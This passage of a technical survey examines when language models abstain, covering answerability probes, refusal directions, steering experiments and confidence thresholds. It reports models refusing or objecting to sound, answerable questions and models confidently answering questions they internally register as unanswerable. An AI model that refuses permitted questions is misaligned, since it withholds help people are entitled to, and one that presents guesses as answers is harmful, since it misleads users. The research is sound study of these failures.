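The first step should remove differences in topic and phrasing that are mostly unrelated to answerability. In the invented pairs used earlier to compare two probes, the answerable questions varied only along the diagonal (1, 1). Removing the component along that diagonal changes the difference of means from (1, 3) to (−1, 1), which is the direction the logistic probe found.

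Across the 22 combinations of model and subject, the detector had a mean AUROC of 0.939, ranging from 0.841 to 0.993. Skipping the first step lowered the mean to 0.907, so most of the signal is detectable without it. But the results differed greatly between kinds of question. The table shows some results for an earlier set of eight models.

| Kind of question | Example | AUROC across eight models |
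|---|---|---|
| Division by zero, maths | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Undefined trigonometric value | tan(π/2) | 0.67–0.87 |
| Inverse of a singular matrix | Rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.55–0.96 |
| Division by zero, Python | 1 / 0 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Missing index or key | [1,2,3][10] | 0.58–0.98 |
| Missing attribute | (5).append(1) | 0.63–0.89 |

Detection is nearly perfect when a visible symbol reveals the problem, but much weaker when finding the problem takes some calculation or knowledge of Python. On singular matrices, Mistral-7B scored 0.55, close to guessing. Du and Hu's two example confabulations, cot(−540°) = 0 and (1).startswith("1") = True, both belong to the weaker categories. An encoding failure is therefore still a plausible explanation for some models and questions.

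Du and Hu matched the two classes for length and found that the direction separates hard answerable questions from easy ones with an AUROC of only 0.61, so it isn't mainly a measure of difficulty. They rule out five alternative explanations, but wording isn't one of them, and a bag-of-words classifier might also learn that a zero after a division sign makes a question unanswerable.

### Is it the direction models use to refuse?

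Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls much of this behaviour. Du and Hu computed this refusal direction for each model by subtracting the average hidden state for 50 harmless prompts from the average for 50 harmful ones. If models used the same mechanism for impossible questions, the cosine between the refusal direction and the recognition direction should be close to 1. The mean cosine was 0.087, an angle of about 85°.

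They also computed a third direction for four of the models by comparing impossible questions where the model pointed out the problem with those it answered anyway. This direction had a mean cosine of 0.40 with the recognition direction and 0.08 with the safety-refusal direction. The direction that marks a question as impossible is therefore partly aligned with the one that predicts whether the model will say so.

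The near-right angle shows that the two signals are different, but it is weaker evidence for a routing failure than it seems. Directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, and a later layer can still connect two of them by reading one and writing to the other.

It also depends on the removal step. In the full hidden states, the mean cosine was 0.240, and it reached 0.781 for Gemma-3-4B on code. Du and Hu attribute most of this overlap to shared topic and format, but the model's later layers receive the full hidden state, including the part the detector discards. The safety-refusal direction also separated answerable maths questions from impossible ones with a mean AUROC of 0.834, so it picks up some difference between the two classes.

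### No refusals, but many corrections

Du and Hu checked each of the four models' responses to 50 impossible questions in each subject. They found no standard refusals, such as "I cannot answer", so a detector of such phrases would have had a recall of zero.

But the models often did abstain in the broader sense. In each combination, between 15 and 29 of about 50 responses identified the problem, for example by calling the value undefined or naming the Python error. These total 184 of 386 usable responses, or 48%. A good language-model judge could flag these, but not the rest.

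### Steering along the recognition direction

Du and Hu tested whether the recognition direction affects behaviour. They added it to the hidden states while the models responded to answerable questions, and counted how many responses changed to claim that the question was invalid. They then subtracted it on impossible questions where the model had named the problem, and counted how many responses changed to ordinary answers. The table gives the best result from four push sizes, in percentage points, after subtracting the effect of a random direction.

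| Model | Maths, added | Maths, subtracted | Code, added | Code, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

All the effects go in the expected direction, and most are too large to dismiss, but the samples are small. For example, Mistral's 44-point effect on code corresponds to 12 of 27 responses. Large pushes often produced gibberish, which Du and Hu counted as no change. The pushes rarely produced standard refusals, so the direction does more than switch on refusal wording. In contrast, Kazei's push on Qwen3-1.7B mostly just set the first word.

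These tests made models wrongly reject good questions or stop noticing bad ones, but neither effect corrects a confabulation. Correcting one requires adding the direction on impossible questions that the model answers. Du and Hu did this in a rougher experiment on 16 models. With the best intervention for each model, the confabulation rate fell by an average of 13 percentage points on maths and 9 on code. Strengthening the signal therefore helped with only a minority of impossible questions, fewer than expected from a simple routing failure.

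The labels add some uncertainty. A language model helped apply written rules to the responses, and Du reviewed only the uncertain cases. A second pass rejected 10 of 37 apparent changes for Mistral on code, though the effect at the best push size stayed at 35 points. The Qwen3-8B results had no second pass. Earlier keyword-based labels gave larger effects in 17 of 24 comparisons.

The evidence is much weaker for other kinds of unanswerable question. On 800 pairs from SQuAD, where the passage may lack the answer, the four models each clearly abstained on zero to four of about 50 unanswerable questions. That left too few abstentions to test subtracting the direction, and adding it had an effect of only 4 to 24 points. For false premises, Du and Hu tested only whether the maths direction could detect them, and its AUROC was 0.59 to 0.90 across eight models.

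### When abstention ignores answerability

An informal 2026 experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 3,369 of SelfAware's more conversational questions. A probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 252 of the 1,032 unanswerable questions, or 24.4%.

The model also abstained on 641 of 2,337 answerable questions, a false-alarm rate of 27.4%, so reluctance to abstain does not alone explain its poor detection. As a yes/no detector, its abstention has an AUROC of (1 + 0.244 − 0.274)/2 = 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Some of the false alarms may have been sensible, because small models get most of SelfAware's answerable questions wrong.

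Both figures in this comparison are uncertain. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, judged whether each response was an abstention. The only check was a reading of 15 examples, whose labels all looked right, but a judge with an 18% error rate would pass that check about one time in 20. If the judge often failed to count hedged replies to questions of taste or speculation as abstentions, the true recall would be higher. The probe's 97.4% is partly due to the wording of the questions, since a bag-of-words classifier does well on SelfAware too.

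The unanswerable questions that Llama answered lay slightly further from the answerable ones, along the difference-of-means direction, than those it abstained on, so a weak signal doesn't seem to explain its answers. Slobodkin and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in reading comprehension. Perhaps the most clearly unanswerable SelfAware questions are personal or playful ones, which a chatbot tends to answer anyway.

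### Reasoning models that notice and carry on

Some of the evidence is in the text that reasoning models write. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five such models on 1,000 maths problems that had been made unsolvable, for example by removing key information. One problem was to evaluate an expression containing the undefined symbol ⊗. A model assumed that ⊗ meant addition and answered 0, even though the prompt had instructed the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable.

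Liu and colleagues divide the failures into hallucinated answers, which the model makes up, and "cognitive fixation", where the model keeps reasoning until it reaches the 10,000-token limit.

| Model | Abstained | Confabulated | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9% | 29.3% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.4% | 23.5% | 54.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35.0% | 27.0% | 38.0% |
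| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 18.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.5% | 17.0% | 30.6% |

Depending on the model, 58% to 70% of failures occurred because the model ran out of tokens. These failures are easier to handle than confabulations because the user gets no false answer and a program can detect them.

To find out whether the models had noticed the problem, Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for a final answer. In 19% to 47% of the cases that ended in confabulation, the model said "I don't know" at least once. But a single abstention was enough for a case to count. On average, the model abstained at only 6% to 37% of the points in those cases, compared with 70% to 87% in the cases where it finally abstained. So in most cases of confabulation, the model had abstained at fewer than half of the points, if at all.

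When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models gave a correct reason at some point in 81% to 99% of failures. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the request reveals that the problem has a defect, which the models may not have noticed otherwise.

Liu and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states from the reasoning, and the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on new problems of the same kind. Unlike Du and Hu's detector, these probes use hidden states from after the model has started writing, so they may partly detect doubt already expressed in the text.

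Their remedy runs the probe at the end of each segment of reasoning. If the predicted probability that the problem is unanswerable passes a threshold, the system ends the reasoning early and inserts an instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if any step depends on missing information. Abstention on a separate test set rose from 17–54%, depending on the model, to 61–78%. Ending the reasoning early without the instruction made all five models confabulate more often than with no intervention, presumably because they had to produce an answer before resolving their uncertainty.

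### A readable signal may not be a usable one

Smaller networks can contain information that they don't use, and *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) reports signs of the same in language models. The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a maths problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. They call the corresponding directions "knowledge" and "verbalization".

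One problem from Xiros and colleagues asks how many licence plates have two different letters, then adds that the two letters must be the same. The knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable from Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states, the verbalization probe classified it as solvable, and the model answered 1,170. Pushing the hidden states along either probe's direction, or both together, didn't measurably change how often Llama or Gemma 4 31B abstained, even though the probes' disagreement looks like a routing failure. The outputs of both probes shifted, so the intervention did reach the hidden states.

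Steering increased abstention in two Qwen models. In the smaller one, however, strong steering also raised abstention on solvable problems from 1% to 60–80%, unless the system steered only when the knowledge probe classified a problem as unsolvable. The name "knowledge probe" is also too strong, because the probe's AUROC was only 0.655 for Llama and it was trained on the correct labels rather than the model's own conclusions.

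Similar gaps between internal signals and output appear in tasks other than answerability. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could often identify a concept's category from Qwen3 14B's hidden states, but that the corresponding directions had little effect on the model's output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer found the correct value in 74% of the trials where a model picked the wrong one from about 50 candidates.

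Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for where the signal is lost. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its scores for its most likely answering word and its most likely abstaining word. The difference predicted whether the full response would be an answer or an abstention 97.6% of the time. Across ten models and three datasets, it also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811. So the signal does reach the output, although the scores still favoured answering for 27% of unanswerable questions.

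Each layer's components add their own numbers to the hidden state, so this difference can be split into a contribution from each component. Nguyen and colleagues found that components favouring an answer tend to act earlier and those favouring abstention later. When a model answers an unanswerable question, the later contributions are too small to outweigh what has built up before them. On this account, the signal that a question is unanswerable can influence the response, but the push towards answering is stronger.

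Strengthening the abstention components didn't make the model better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It cut wrong answers on unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised false alarms from 32.0% to 41.5%, leaving the AUROC of the yes/no decision at 0.69. A classifier trained on the components' separate contributions had an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.782 for their sum on the same test questions. The model therefore loses information when it adds the contributions together. However, removing the answer-favouring components also made the models answer *more* often, so the names don't fully describe what the components do.

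### Did post-training create the gap?

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chatbot, is a plausible cause. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning which rewards only correct final answers discourages abstention. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". A model trained this way may keep guessing even when no answer can be right. AbstentionBench's comparison of reasoning models with the models they were built from is consistent with this argument.

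Du and Hu found that recognition and safety refusal are already separate before post-training. They compared six base models with their instruct versions, using a closely related model where the exact base wasn't available. On maths, the recognition direction had a mean AUROC of 0.977 in the base models. Its cosine with the safety-refusal direction was already low and changed by only −0.008 to +0.110 in the instruct versions, so the two directions were slightly closer together in some of them.

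This doesn't rule out post-training as a cause. Du and Hu couldn't compute base models' direction for pointing out the problem, because doing so requires responses from a model that follows instructions. Their comparison therefore can't show whether post-training weakened the link between detecting an impossible question and pointing out the problem. Post-training could also change how a model uses these directions without changing the directions themselves.

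Training can strengthen the link between detecting missing information and abstaining. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a language-model judge to check whether a model's reasoning mentioned that information was missing. They then trained two models with reinforcement learning on problems with missing premises. Abstention rose from 21.1% to 63.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and from 18.6% to 52.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The trained models still answered some problems after noticing that information was missing, since their reasoning identified this in 77.8% and 64.7% of cases respectively.

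Gu and colleagues nearly closed this remaining gap by training models to state whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it. If the model says the problem is unanswerable, it has to stop reasoning and abstain. The reward also penalises abstention on well-defined problems, so the model can't score well by always declining. The trained models abstained in almost every case where they had detected missing information. The method can't help when the model misjudges whether a problem is answerable, and its success on missing premises doesn't show that it would work on impossible coding tasks or false premises.

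## How many good answers survive each way of abstaining?

A model that abstains on every question never confabulates, but it is useless. Acting on a detector's warnings makes sense only if doing so prevents enough bad answers to justify losing some good ones. Coverage measures how many good answers survive, whereas the answer rate is the share of *all* questions that the model answers.

### One threshold, many operating points

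Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. From most to least confident, its answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. A developer can choose how many to show.

| Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0 | 0% | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Top 6 | 1 | 17% | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Top 8 | 2 | 25% | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| All 10 | 4 | 40% | 6/6 = 1.00 |

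Hiding the last two answers removes half of the errors without hiding any good answers, but every stricter threshold hides some good ones. Relying on the model's own refusals gives the developer only one row of such a table.

That makes refusing models hard to compare. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but the second gives far more right answers. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy on the 5% of questions it is most confident about.

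Zhang and colleagues compared error rates at equal answer rates. One training method they tested, TruthRL, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions in between. Retraining with different rewards for abstention changed the answer rate by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. TruthRL made fewer errors than a confidence threshold on the original model, but mainly because training had improved the answers. Of the answers it withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. Training a model only for accuracy and then applying a probe with a threshold gave an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and the threshold could still be adjusted.

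Prompting a model to abstain can lose many correct answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older model, 1,000 multiple-choice questions. It got 63.7% right when it had to choose an answer. With an option to abstain and advice to be careful, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. If few answers changed between the two runs, about 47% of the correct answers survived, along with 37% of the wrong ones. On similar questions, the model's confidence separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, so applying an external threshold to that confidence should have kept many more correct answers for the same number of errors.

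Stating a threshold in the prompt doesn't reliably help. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a given threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points.

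Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, to P(True) scores converted to probabilities using labelled answers. At a threshold of 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, while the "I abstain" prompt answered 7% and got 82% right. The models could answer about 47% of the questions correctly, so coverage was about 0.69 with the external threshold and 0.12 with the prompt. At 0.9, the external threshold answered only 4%. The method also depended on suitable labels, since a threshold of 0.75 scored worse than abstaining on every question when the conversion was fitted on one trivia dataset and applied to another.

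### Right, wrong and unanswerable

A confidence threshold has to stop both wrong answers to answerable questions and direct answers to unanswerable ones. Wagner sorted SelfAware questions into three groups to measure how well one score can handle both. The table shows the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standardised units.

| Score | Answerable, model right | Answerable, model wrong | Unanswerable |
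|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability, from hidden states | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates the first group from the other two, and the hidden-state score separates the third group from the first two. The other four models show much the same pattern.

Wagner then trained the same kind of classifier, a logistic regression, for each combination of signal and target. The AUROCs are below.

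| Signal and target | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, predicting correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence, predicting answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden states, predicting correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden states, predicting answerability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

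Confidence predicted answerability poorly in every model. Hidden states predicted both answerability and correctness, and in the three larger models they predicted correctness at least as well as confidence did. A developer with access to hidden states could therefore train one probe for answerability and another for correctness, and ignore confidence, although Wagner didn't test that policy. The correctness figures are rough because the models got few questions right; the 95% interval for the 14B model's confidence, for example, runs from 0.51 to 0.76. The answerability figures depend heavily on how SelfAware's questions are worded.

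### Two thresholds with separate limits

Wagner's policy answers a question only if its answerability score and the model's confidence both pass their own thresholds. It has two limits: the model may answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions, and at most 50% of the answerable questions that it would get wrong. The data are split into three parts:

1. Train the scores and choose the thresholds on the first part.
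2. Freeze everything and count failures on the second.
3. Measure coverage on the third.

In the second step, Wagner calculates an upper bound on the true failure rate, because a low failure count could be luck. With no failures in n questions, the bound q solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 0 failures in 41, this is 0.07, which is within the 15% limit. Wagner certifies a policy if both bounds are within their limits. One failure in 28 gives a bound of 0.16, which is over the 15% limit, and that one failure was enough to prevent any policy from being certified on Qwen 3B.

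The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. All four policies were certified, and none answered any of the 41 unanswerable questions in the second part. The learned combination merges the two scores into one number.

| Policy | Coverage | Wrong answers let through | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 5/16 = 0.31 | 1/18 | 0.24 |
| Answerability only | 7/16 = 0.44 | 2/18 | 0.31 |
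| Two thresholds | 12/16 = 0.75 | 3/18 | 0.38 |
| Learned combination | 13/16 = 0.81 | 3/18 | 0.38 |

A policy that uses only confidence needs a strict threshold to reject unanswerable questions, and that threshold also rejects most of the correct answers. But coverage is measured on only 16 correct answers. An exact 95% interval for 12 out of 16 runs from about 0.48 to 0.93, and the two best policies differ by one question.

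The 50% limit is also lenient. Llama answered 42% of the answerable questions correctly. Out of 100 such questions, a coverage of 0.75 would let through about 32 right answers, and the limit would allow up to 29 wrong ones. At the observed rate of 3 in 18, about 10 wrong answers would get through, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that rate. Limits of 20% and 30% were not certified on any model, partly because each model got only 18 to 23 questions wrong in the second part of the data.

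The two-threshold policy was certified on only two of the five models, and each single-threshold policy on three. Wagner writes that the two-threshold policy was the only one certified on Qwen 14B, but the detailed results also list answerability alone as certified there, with a coverage of 0.35 compared with 0.47 for the two-threshold policy.

Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits. It certified the two-threshold policy 68 times on Llama and 18 to 32 times on each of three other models. Llama's average coverage in the certified runs was 0.59, so the original 0.75 came from a fairly lucky split. On new questions, no certified policy exceeded the limit for unanswerable questions, and at most 1 in 18 exceeded the limit for wrong answers.

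The learned combination makes sense if a developer cares only whether an answer is right. If a question has a 0.9 chance of being answerable, and the model has a 0.6 chance of answering it correctly when it is, the overall chance of a right answer is 0.54, and one threshold on that number is enough. Two thresholds are easier to adjust when one kind of failure is worse than the other, such as when a company tolerates some factual errors but not invented answers to unanswerable questions.

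Coverage is much lower for natural false premises. On *CREPE*, Wagner used a single answerability threshold and capped answers to false-premise questions at 15%. On the four models where this cap was certified, the policy answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions. Certification succeeded in about half of the random splits.

### Checking premises only when the probe is suspicious

A model can correct a false premise instead of abstaining. Wagner tested this on 120 *CREPE* questions with false premises and 120 sound ones, none of them used to train the probe. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 8B never explicitly challenged a false premise. When Wagner added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, the model challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions, in one case by wrongly claiming that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

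In the next version, the program gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspicious. The table compares this with giving the instruction for a random 35%. Precision is the share of challenges that were aimed at false premises.

| Instruction given | Llama: false / sound challenged | Llama: precision | Qwen 7B: false / sound challenged | Qwen 7B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
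| Always | 74% / 57% | 56% | 76% / 78% | 49% |
| At random | 26% / 20% | 57% | 27% / 27% | 50% |
| When the probe is suspicious | 42% / 14% | 75% | 41% / 16% | 72% |

Wagner says that the probe roughly triples precision, but for Llama precision rose from about 56% to 75%. The claim may come from the ratio of correct to mistaken challenges, which rose from 1.3 to 3. Precision would be lower in practice. If a quarter of questions had false premises, as in *CREPE*'s original mix, the probe would raise precision from 30% to 50%.

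People who ask sound questions benefit most, since only 14% of them would get a needless objection instead of 57%. But Llama also misses more false premises, and its AUROC as a yes/no detector rises only from 0.585 to 0.64.

Some of the challenges also misidentify the error. In an automated comparison, 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises matched *CREPE*'s reference corrections. At that rate, the probe-guided version would properly correct about 22% of false premises, although the comparison probably rejected some good corrections that were worded differently.

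### Entropy combined with a correctness probe

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats across samples, but a probe may catch some of them. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) used a logistic probe to predict from the prompt's last hidden state whether the model would answer correctly. A second logistic regression combined the probe's output with semantic entropy from ten samples. The table shows AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA.

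| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Combining the probe with semantic entropy is appealing for Qwen because many of its answers, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero but different probe scores. But for Llama and Ministral, semantic entropy worked better alone. Across all four models and three datasets, the combination had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in only 5 of 12 cases. Its average AUROC was higher on TriviaQA but lower on both medical datasets. With about 150 test questions per case, many of these differences could be due to chance.

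Phillips and colleagues report broad gains from combining signals, which fairly describes their results for two scores that take less compute, the answer's average log-probability and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy. They trained the combination on the same questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on its training questions than on new ones, so the combination may give the probe too much weight.

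AUROC can hide an improvement among the most confident answers, which matters when few errors are acceptable. For Ministral on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, the combination had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy (0.791 against 0.811). But its error rate, averaged over all answer rates, exceeded that of a perfect ranking by less (0.114 against 0.132).

Adding a signal can also make detection worse. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), output features alone had AUROCs of 0.770 to 0.833, and adding hidden states lowered them to 0.748 to 0.793. A small set of well-chosen internal features may be enough. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) used three features from one middle layer to decide when to abstain. Accuracy rose from 62% to 81% with 53% of questions answered, so the method kept about 69% of the right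 answers and 26% of the wrong ones.

### Choosing a method

If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, and abstaining does neither, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds k/(k + 1). This threshold is 0.75 for k = 3 and 0.95 for k = 19.

A strict limit on the error rate can require a lot of abstention even with a perfect detector. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a result that a model with an error rate of μ must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of questions to reduce the error rate among its remaining answers to α. Llama gets 58% of SelfAware's answerable questions wrong, so reducing its error rate to 10% would require abstaining on at least 53% of them. A better detector loses fewer good answers but can't lower that minimum.

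A developer can instead limit how many good answers are lost. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, did this for a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Before any change, the model answered 4,907 of 5,626 answerable questions correctly. All the probe rows below use the same probe.

| Method | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Good answers lost | Coverage |
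|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6% | 0 | 1.000 |
| Probe, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0.939 |
| Training the model to abstain | 87.5% | 140 | 0.971 |
| Probe, loss limit of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0.998 |
| Probe, loss limit of zero | 61.9% | 0 | 1.000 |

The default threshold suits someone who mainly wants to avoid confabulation, while the 0.5% limit suits a product whose users already rely on its answers. Setting the limit requires only answerable questions with known answers, but training the probe also requires unanswerable ones. Neither loss-limited version lost a good answer on 912 questions about new images with the thresholds unchanged.

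Where the hidden states are available, a probe is the natural choice for a system that must respond quickly, because it adds only milliseconds, while sampling requires several responses. The probe also needs labels from the intended use. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on 8,000 labelled answers to select which answers to show. On TriviaQA, it showed answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A threshold on the original model's P(True) showed answers to 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. The trained copy therefore gave about 26 right answers per 100 questions, compared with about 16 for the threshold. On a second dataset, with no new labels, 43% of the answers it showed were wrong, and it scored worse than abstaining on every question.

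If a provider reveals token probabilities but not hidden states, P(True) is a starting point that takes little compute, and semantic entropy is an option when there is time to sample several answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token probabilities and meaning across the same samples, but still has trouble detecting errors that the model makes confidently every time.

Users who see only text can still set a crude threshold by asking the same question five times and requiring three, four or five matching answers. Requiring full agreement worked well against false premises in the audit by Pandey and colleagues. It makes most sense when errors have serious consequences and a delay is acceptable.

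Evaluators can also count refusals, but they have to decide how to count hedged replies. In *MARO* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, one system refused all ten unanswerable questions in each run, but also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. Another never cleanly refused. On unanswerable questions, it mostly said that the information was missing and then offered related information. This might help a careful reader, but a program could pass the text on as an answer.
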